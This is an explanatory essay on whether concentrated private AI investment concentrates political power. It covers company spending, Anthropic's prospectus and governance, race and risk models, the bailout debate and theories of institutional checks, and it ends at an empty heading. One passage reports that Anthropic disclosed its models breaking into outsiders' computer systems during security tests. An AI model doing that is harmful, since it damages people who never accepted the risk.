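# Democratic control over concentrated private bets on transformative technologies

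## The claim, its terms and the sums at stake

A transformative technology is one that could change the economy, warfare or government as widely as electricity or nuclear energy did. Private companies often develop such technologies at their own risk, and they can end up with anything from heavy losses to great wealth and influence over public life. Americans argued over how far courts, legislatures and regulators should govern these bets when the telephone network grew into a private monopoly, and again over atomic energy, communications satellites and the human genome. In the last few years the argument has centred on artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies are spending sums on the scale of national budgets.

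### What the companies are spending

The usual measure of the AI bet is capital spending, meaning what companies pay for data centres, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. Four American companies account for much of it. At the end of October 2026, Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put the total of their own forecasts for the year at $720–740 billion. The table compares Fitzgerald's figures with what the companies had spent by September, taken from a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

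| Company | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October | Spent, January–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $175.7bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $132bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | $106bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $83.1bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | $496.7bn |

The forecasts are company statements, and companies revise them. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The spending figures come from accounts for part of a year, which companies normally publish without a full audit. Not all of the money goes to AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses.

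Even so, investment is straining the four companies' finances. Their operations brought in $498 billion of cash in those nine months, and investment took nearly all of it. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after investment. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations earned, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Only Microsoft spent less than its operations earned.

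OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from anonymous sources. The firmest figure is the $852 billion valuation that the company announced on 31 March, according to The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026). In November, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI had raised a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

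OpenAI's revenue is less certain. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026), published at the end of September, took its figure from unnamed sources. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a much lower figure, unchanged for two months. Both figures project a yearly total from recent sales, so they conflict unless the sources were counting different things. The lower figure is more consistent with a December report by The Information, also based on unnamed sources, which CNA summarised in *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). According to that report, OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies only about $35 billion for 2026. It also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027.

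Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, is better documented because it had to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. American securities rules require such a filing to include audited accounts for full years but allow unaudited ones for the months since. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion and a net loss of $41.9 billion, which should therefore be audited figures. *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (The National, 2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, with nearly $17 billion of it in the third quarter.

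Most of the $104 billion net loss for those nine months came from an accounting charge rather than from operations. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, and as the shares gained value it had to record a larger liability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributed $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year to this charge. The operating loss for the same months was $693 million.

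Anthropic's spending commitments are a better guide to the size of its bet. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, and expects about half to fall due before the end of 2030. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

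Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options, and the shares closed their first day 17% higher, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Market prices are public, but they reflect what buyers hope for.

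Universities and governments build few notable AI models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of those from 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before. Researchers decide which models count as notable, so the increase matters more than the exact share.

### The terms

A *high-variance bet* is an investment whose possible results range from near-total loss to a very large gain. Suppose one investment of $100 returns $110 for certain, and another returns $1,100 with a probability of one in ten and otherwise nothing. Both return $110 on average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average, is zero for the safe investment and $330 for the gamble. Economists have several explanations for why a firm might prefer the gamble.

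With AI, the possible gains and losses extend well beyond the investors. When an oil company drills a dry well, the loss falls almost entirely on its shareholders. Anthropic's management wrote of both a coming "age of miracles" and "existential risks to society" in the company's prospectus.

*Political power* is the ability to decide, or to prevent others from deciding, matters that bind a whole society. Because this includes prevention, a company that can reliably block laws has political power even if it never drafts one. *Power concentration* is a shift of political power to so few people that others can no longer check or remove them. A prime minister with a huge majority has a great deal of power, but it is not concentrated in this sense if courts can overrule her and voters can dismiss her.

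Market share is different from political power. The Japanese firm YKK makes a very large share of the world's zips, but this gives it little influence over any country's laws. The National Rifle Association, an American membership group, has almost no share of the gun market. In April 2013 it campaigned against a Senate amendment to extend background checks on gun buyers, and the amendment got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. The campaign was surely not the only cause, but blocking a law is an exercise of political power, and the group didn't need market share to do it. A dominant seller does gain political power when a government cannot do without its product. This is one of several routes from money to power that political scientists study.

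*Democratic control* means control by public bodies that act under law, answer to voters and courts, and can stop or change a private decision. *State control* means control by a government, whether or not legislatures, courts and voters can check it. If a president secretly ordered an AI company to hand over a model and no court could review the order, that would be state control without democratic control. An agency that can only publish advice has neither kind of control. A company's shareholders and trustees may restrain its managers effectively, but this is not democratic control because they are not public bodies.

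### The claim in five premises

The claim is that concentrated private bets on transformative technologies concentrate political power unless public institutions govern them. It rests on five premises:

1. A few people decide on the bets.
2. A winner could gain political power as well as profit.
3. Part of any loss falls on outsiders.
4. Markets and existing law do not check this enough.
5. Public institutions can check it without becoming a worse concentration of power themselves.

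The premises support different parts of the claim. Someone who rejects the premise about losses can still worry about power, though outsiders then have a weaker claim to a say. If they reject only the premise about public institutions, they accept the whole account of the problem but think democratic control would be worse.

**A few people decide.** Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and buyers of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, according to *Anthropic IPO* in Financial Express. A separate trust elects and removes most of the board, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the public can buy only one of the company's five classes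 of common stock. Amazon and Microsoft have no founders' share of this kind, and their shareholders can in principle vote the directors out, but shareholders are a small part of the public that would live with the results.

**A winner could gain political power.** This is much harder to establish from financial figures, since a high valuation does not by itself give anyone a say in legislation. Better evidence would be a government's dependence on the product, or money turned into influence over elections and laws. Dependence among businesses is growing. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid it at least $100,000 in a year. Anthropic is also in a legal fight with the US Department of War. This could be a sign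 of power, because few suppliers could risk such a fight, or a sign that the company remains subject to the law.

**Part of any loss falls on outsiders.** Unlike people who bought Anthropic's shares, the owners of the computer systems that its models broke into during security tests did not choose their risk. Anthropic disclosed those incidents in its prospectus, along with an estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

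People disagree about whether the public would also bear financial losses. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, dismissed the worry in November, saying that "really big-pocketed companies" might "pounce if somebody has trouble". If he is right, taxpayers would be safer, but the strongest firms would absorb the weak ones and even fewer people would make the decisions.

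Markets and existing law do not check these bets enough. OpenAI had to accept less money at a lower valuation than it wanted, and Anthropic's prospective buyers cut their valuation of the company by hundreds of billions of dollars in the weeks before the sale. But investors were mainly concerned with whether the spending would be profitable, and competition may push companies to take more risks with safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core plan is to build AI that helps build its own successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

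Securities law forced Anthropic to describe its risks, which is why the best figures on the company exist. But the law protects people who are deciding whether to buy shares, and gives no say to those who would rather nobody took the risk. Elections may have more effect. After the US midterms in November 2026, investors worried about new obstacles to building data centres.

**Public institutions can do better.** Any institution powerful enough to stop a trillion-dollar company could also do harm, so this premise depends on whether democratic control can stay distinct from state control in practice. On the day of the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety required and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. "Political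 pressure" could mean a politician's demand to release an unsafe model, in which case the promise is reassuring, but it could also mean a law passed by an elected legislature, which a company should not resist.

### Who makes the claim and who rejects it

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argues that a few people are gambling with everyone's future without the consent of the rest of us. Others focus on the gains and propose that the public should own part of the winning companies. AI developers have also raised the worry about power, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in August 2026. His warning is weak evidence that the claim is true, since an established company can profit from rules that burden newcomers, but it does show that the worry is not confined to the industry's critics.

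Some opponents fear the state more than the companies. In the classic version of this objection, *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that private wealth is a check on government, and that a government that also controls the economy has nothing left to restrain it. On this view, the premise about public institutions fails even if the other four are true.

Others expect competition to limit the power of large AI companies. Marc Andreessen, a venture investor, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that these companies should be free to build as fast as they can, so long as government does not shield them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He has a stake in the matter, since his firm reportedly invested in OpenAI's November round, but the revenue figures do support his side. Anthropic is five years old, and its third-quarter sales amount to about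 $68 billion a year, compared with about $50 billion reported for OpenAI. If those numbers are roughly right, a newcomer has overtaken the company that set off the boom, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an early winner keeps its lead. The way Anthropic grew is a problem for Andreessen's side, though, because nearly half of its revenue passes through cloud marketplaces that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the four companies in the table above.

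## Why firms take high-variance bets and who bears the losses

Andreessen expects competition to restrain AI companies. Economists who study competition have found that it can also lead a sensible firm to take a gamble that loses money on average. The law on company debts can have the same effect even on a firm with no rivals.

### Limited liability

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the company cannot pay its debts, its lenders are not repaid in full. Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that limited liability therefore shifts risk to lenders rather than removing it, and they analyzed how this affects which projects a firm chooses.

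Suppose a firm owes its lenders $8 billion and must choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project returns $10 billion for certain. The risky one has a 30% chance of returning $30 billion and otherwise returns nothing, so it averages $9 billion and is the worse investment. But the owners receive only what is left after the debt. The safe project leaves them $2 billion, while the risky one gives them a 30% chance of $22 billion, or $6.6 billion on average, so they prefer the risky one.

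Now suppose that failure also costs outsiders 10, perhaps because a faulty system damages the computers of people who never dealt with the firm. Failure has a probability of 0.7, so outsiders lose 7 on average.

| Average result for | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 2 | 6.6 |
| Lenders | 8 | 2.4 |
| Outsiders | 0 | −7 |
| Everyone together | 10 | 2 |

The owners gain 4.6 by gambling. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, this gain is the 5.6 transferred from the lenders minus the 1 that the firm loses in total value.

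Lenders who foresee this will charge more. If they lend 8 and expect the firm to gamble, they need the firm to promise to repay about 26.7, because a 30% chance of 26.7 is worth 8. The owners would then keep 1 on average, less than the 2 they could have had by convincing the lenders that they would choose the safe project, so they have a reason to accept loan terms that restrict them. But Jensen and Meckling thought that for such terms to protect lenders completely, the lenders would almost have to run the firm themselves.

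Unlike lenders, outsiders can't charge a higher interest rate to cover the risk. They can sue after the damage, but a bankrupt firm may have nothing to pay them with, so the owners leave the outsiders' loss of 7 out of their calculation.

This incentive is stronger the more a firm owes compared with what it owns. It is probably weak at Amazon or Microsoft, which have other large businesses to lose. It may be stronger at Anthropic because of its purchase commitments. A supplier with a long contract is in much the same position as a lender, at least if Anthropic cannot cancel.

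### Contests and races

A firm without debts may still gamble if it is losing a contest. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, modelled two competitors whose income depends on how far one is ahead of the other. Each can make its progress more or less erratic but cannot change its average speed. There is a limit to how much a firm can earn by extending its lead or lose by falling further behind. A firm far ahead therefore has little to gain from a lucky jump and a lot to lose from a bad one, and the reverse is true for a firm far behind. As a result, patient competitors play safe when well ahead and take risks when well behind. Under some conditions both gamble when the contest is close, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

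In that model, the risky move is as good on average as the safe one. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) allows it to be worse, and also allows firms to quit. The follower still takes the risky move, however bad it is, until the gap becomes so large that the follower quits. The leader plays safe but is ready to gamble if the follower catches up.

There is limited experimental evidence that people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a game about developing AI. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied.

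The experiment didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). All the risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment didn't test how people treat danger to others.

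Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a disaster also hurts the winner. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

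In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

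Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the right-hand side is above 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With four teams it is 75%. If those four teams halve their enmity, it falls back to 50%.

In this example, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk. If the four teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the same paper's formulas give an 80% chance of disaster. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. More teams usually add danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

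The result depends on the assumption that safety always slows development. This is less true where customers pay for reliability, or where an accident would shut a company down before it finished.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies, each deciding how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the prospects of all three, but each company counts only its own share of that loss. The race runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that is best for the three jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

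These numbers are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the model reproduced the racing speed. In the model, impatience and ignoring the others' losses account for less than a tenth of what it takes to keep companies racing so fast, and the prize for finishing first has to account for the rest. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

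Gan and Armstrong's team seem to disagree about openness because they model it differently. In Gan's model, companies that publish all their findings at once lose any lead over each other and slow down to the jointly best pace. In the older model by Armstrong's team, the teams only learn who is ahead. Gan adds that real companies publish late and keep some of their research private.

### Four firms, one winner

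If four equally good firms each try the risky project and their results are independent, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, so at least one succeeds 76% of the time. Exactly one succeeds with probability 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 41%. So when any firm succeeds, there is a single winner 54% of the time.

None of these firms has better staff or a better product than the others, so whichever one wins does so by luck alone. A lone winner is therefore not evidence of unusual skill or foul play. Whether the winner gains political power depends on how badly governments need what it sells and how soon the other firms can try again.

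If all four bets instead depend on the same unknown, such as whether businesses will pay enough for AI, they succeed together 30% of the time and fail together 70% of the time. No firm ever wins alone, but the whole group is almost three times as likely to collapse as when the bets are independent. Outsiders lose 28 on average in both cases, but with correlated bets they face a 70% chance of losing 40 at once. Correlated bets are therefore more worrying for someone who mainly fears a crash, but less so for someone who mainly fears a dominant company.

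Firms have some choice over how closely their results are tied to their rivals'. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, imagined two laboratories choosing between two lines of research, where laboratories on the same line succeed or fail together. The leader wants to be on the same line as its rival, because its lead then survives either way. The laggard can only catch up on a different line, so it leans towards the slightly less promising one and, on average, falls further behind. If one line is much better, both laboratories take it, and their results become correlated. Cabral warned that these findings might not hold for more than two competitors.

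The large AI companies' bets are probably fairly correlated, since the companies train similar models and have invested in one another. On 20 November 2026, Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into possible accounting problems at the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell more than 12% amid a broad fall in technology shares, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’*. AI shares rebounded the following Monday, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Share prices can also move together because investors panic, so these movements are only weak evidence that the projects would fail together.

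### Whose risk tolerance should count

Outsiders may be willing to accept some danger if they share in the gains. How much they should accept is a separate question from how much a firm finds profitable.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked what risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption at a rate *g* for each year of use, and carries a probability δ of ending humanity in each of those years. Society should keep using it until consumption per person reaches the level *c*\* at which

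*v*(*c*\*) = *g* / δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a person's annual consumption. Jones put it at about 6 for the United States today, since economists commonly value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar benefits them less.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should continue until the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a fixed upper limit as consumption grows.

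| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the right-hand side is 5, which is below 6. Society then shouldn't use the AI at all, even when γ is 1. Jones called both risk figures "completely made up" and used them only to show how sensitive the answer is.

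Health benefits justify more risk than growth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In a second version of the model, with a one-off risk and γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if AI only speeds up growth, and up to 29% if it also halves the death rate.

People will disagree about how much risk to accept even if they agree on the facts. Jones noted that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption and so would accept more risk than rich people. If he is right, a poor majority might vote to go faster than a cautious billionaire would like, so democratic control would not always mean more caution. But everyone in his model gets the same rise in consumption. The founder of a winning AI company would get far more, and could well accept a risk that is not worth taking for everyone else. Choosing one value of γ for a whole society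 is a political decision, and a company that goes ahead on its own has in effect made that decision for everyone.

Jones left out some considerations that favour caution. Safety research might lower the risk, which would make it worth waiting. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover.

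### The argument over a bailout

The state can also bear the financial losses through a *public backstop*, which is an explicit or expected promise that it will cover part of a private loss. In the worked example, lenders protected themselves by charging more. If they expect the government to repay them, whether or not it has explicitly promised to, they will lend 8 in return for a promised repayment of 8, even to a firm they know will gamble. The owners then keep their 6.6, and taxpayers lose 5.6 on average.

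In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. Within hours she withdrew the suggestion and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then said that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, but confirmed that it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout.

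Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks that the administration's ties to AI executives and donors raised the risk of a bailout, according to Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry*. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that a bailout had already begun, because long government contracts would support the companies if private customers left.

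On 29 October 2026, the House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, with eleven colleagues, introduced a resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies. According to Townhall, it opposes emergency loans, capital injections and large payoffs for departing executives, and calls for helping workers, retirees and poor communities instead. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate. Nobody had proposed a rescue yet, and HR NEWS (2026) described the bailout as a warning rather than a plan.

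The idea also has support on the right. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), an opinion piece, urged Republicans to adopt it, arguing that investors check a company more carefully when they expect to bear its losses. It added that OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the government could weaken this scrutiny, since investors may doubt that a government would let a company it partly owns fail.

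Such a promise is hard to make believable. The House resolution would not bind anyone even if it passed, and legislators may change their minds in a crisis. In September 2008 the House voted down a bank rescue, share prices plunged, and four days later it passed an amended version. Lenders who remember this might reasonably ignore a resolution. Rules that make companies hold more of their own money against losses would probably do more, because they work before a crisis starts.

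A government can also help companies without paying them. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or tax relief. Their examples of covert help include an SEC decision that effectively exempted some data centre debt from important rules, and a White House request in November 2026 that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. They are campaigning against the bill, and calling it a bailout is an exaggeration, since it speeds up building permits for companies that are not failing. The liability limit is a better example. In the worked example, it would leave outsiders bearing more of their loss of 7, whether or not the firm was in trouble.

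Financial authorities have treated a crash as a real possibility. The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of December 2025 cited industry projections of more than $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that lenders could therefore lose money too if AI share prices fell. The White House sounded calmer in November 2026, when Hassett suggested that strong companies would buy weak ones.

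Much of the lending is hard to see. According to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*, the House resolution puts AI companies' debts in the trillions and says they raised much of this in private credit markets, where investment funds lend directly and publish little. The resolution was written to make a case, so its total deserves some caution. The secrecy also makes it harder for officials to judge how far losses would spread.

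### What risky investment has paid for

High-variance private investment has also paid for much valuable innovation. Investors funded the drug company Moderna for about ten years before it brought its first product, a Covid-19 vaccine, to market, although public money helped pay for the vaccine's development and trials. Few people would have put their savings into such a company if they had also risked losing their homes. Jensen and Meckling argued that without limited liability, every shareholder would also have to keep track of the company's debts and the other shareholders' wealth.

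The four-firm example also supports this side. Each firm has a 30% chance of success, but with four independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 76%. If the success is a vaccine, most people would gladly accept several bankruptcies to get it.

Outsiders usually share in the gains from success too, which the worked example left out. Suppose success is worth an extra *B* to them. The risky project is then worth 2 + 0.3*B* to everyone combined, which exceeds the safe project's 10 once *B* is above about 27. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2% of the value that new technology created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. The firm's own gain from success is 30, so if AI is anything like the average innovation, *B* could be many times larger than 27, and society should want the gamble.

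Nordhaus's estimate is an average over decades of mostly ordinary products, few of which could do much harm to strangers when they failed, so it is weak evidence about a technology whose makers warn of catastrophe. It also doesn't settle who should bear the losses, since the people who lose from a failure may not be the ones who would have gained from a success.

One answer is to make the firm set aside 10 of its owners' money in advance to compensate outsiders. The owners would then expect to lose 0.4 from the risky project, and would choose the safe one. But they would make the same choice even if *B* were 1,000, because they would pay for all of the harm and receive none of the wider benefit. Governments that want such a technology therefore have a reason to shield its makers from part of the loss, as Congress did in 1957 when it capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident.

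## What research on institutions says about concentrated power

A government that wants a technology enough to protect its makers from losses may also find it hard to restrain them. Political scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about what keeps companies and governments in check, and about which is more dangerous.

### Rival offices and credible promises

In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that officials will check one another if each has influence of their own to defend. He doubted that written limits would be enough, because ambitious people ignore them. Each branch of government therefore needs ways to resist the others, such as the president's veto or Congress's control of the budget, and its members need a selfish reason to use them. If a president's overreach reduces senators' own influence, they will resist even if they don't care about the Constitution.

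Madison's scheme of rival offices checking each other fails when senators care more about their party than about the Senate. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that party loyalty usually outweighs loyalty to the institution, so Congress checks a president of the other party much more readily than one of its own. Madison also designed his scheme for a government, and it offers little guidance on companies. Congress can override a president's veto, but no rival office can overturn a company's decision to train an AI model unless a law creates one.

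*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending Madison's checks and balances to some AI systems, treating them as a fourth actor in society alongside people, the state and enterprises. This classification is based on what the systems do and implies nothing about whether they are conscious. But Madison's officials resist each other because they have ambitions of their own. An AI system that serves its developer's aims has no such reason to resist the developer, so counting the two as separate actors could hide who is responsible.

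Rulers can sometimes gain by giving up power. Charles II of England stopped repaying his bankers in 1672, and nobody could make him pay. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 solved this problem. Parliament had shown that it could replace a king, and it gained control of taxation, so lenders began to believe the government's promises. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

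Interest rates fell slowly, which is a problem for this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688, so the new constitution cannot have convinced lenders at once. David Stasavage found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party that many lenders supported, were in power. Parliament seems to have kept its promises to lenders partly because lenders had allies in it. Most people who would suffer from an AI accident have no comparable influence over developers, so they cannot hold a company to a safety promise in the same way.

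### Power that comes from money

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from law, from *de facto* power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), they show how an elite can use de facto power to cancel out a legal reform.

In a simplified version of their model, an elite spends θ on lobbying, bribes or private force, and each unit of spending buys φ units of power. Democracy gives ordinary citizens η extra units. The elite's chance of getting its way is *F*(φθ − η), which rises with its advantage in power, and getting its way is worth *R*. The elite keeps spending until one more unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected gain:

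φ × *F*′(φθ − η) × *R* = 1

Here *F*′ is the increase in the chance of winning from one more unit of power. If a reform raises η by 10 and φ is 2, the elite spends 5 more. This restores its old advantage, so it wins as often as before and the reform doesn't change policy. Citizens don't respond in the same way because each is one of millions and would gain almost nothing by paying for a campaign alone.

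Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South after the Civil War. The constitution gave Black men the vote in 1870, but white landowners kept their land. By the early 1900s, white southerners had used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from most Black citizens, and the plantations still ran on cheap labour.

The exact cancellation depends on the assumption that extra power always costs the elite the same. If a reform makes extra power expensive enough, the elite stops seeking it. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let federal officials register voters themselves, and in Mississippi the registration rate among Black adults rose from about 7% to about 60% in roughly two years. Acemoglu and Robinson, with two colleagues, later found that countries collect more tax as a share of GDP after they become democratic, but found no consistent effect on inequality. Legal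 reform can therefore work against a wealthy elite, but it may need an enforcer whom the elite can't bribe or intimidate.

Companies may influence policy without spending anything on politics. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that governments in market economies depend on businesses to invest and hire, because voters punish a government for unemployment. Officials therefore avoid policies that might discourage investment, even if nobody lobbies or threatens them. Political scientists call this influence *structural power*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta should have a good deal of it because they invest so much.

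David Vogel pointed out that American companies lost one fight after another over environmental and consumer laws between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, which should rarely happen if structural power were as strong as Lindblom thought. A company's power also depends on whether it can do business elsewhere. Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the bank rescues of 2008 and found that HSBC could refuse the British government's money because it did most of its business abroad. Healthy American banks depended on the American market and its regulators, so they took the US government's money even when they didn't want it. AI companies are somewhere in between, because they can't move a finished data centre but can build the next one in another country.

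In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales described a cycle in which a company with market power can earn high profits, spend some of them on political influence, and use that influence to protect its market power. He called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. He thought its strength depended on conditions such as campaign finance rules, the press and the independence of prosecutors. However, large companies often want opposite things from government, and economists have long wondered why they spend so little on politics if the returns are so high.

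### Unchecked power in kind hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to a company's unchecked power even if the company never abused it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defined domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices at will. A slave with a kind master may suffer no interference, but he still has to stay in the master's favour, and he is not free. Similarly, a developer that could cut off the AI systems a country's hospitals depend on would dominate the hospitals even if it sincerely promised not to and kept its word.

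Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on the probability of interference, so you lose very little of it if someone could harm you but almost certainly never will. Pettit's definition of domination may also cover too much, since almost any group of neighbours could together overpower one person. And a state strong enough to prevent private domination could dominate people itself. Pettit answers that a state doesn't dominate citizens who share control over it and can contest its decisions. His case for public control therefore depends on elections and courts that work.

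### The state as the greater danger

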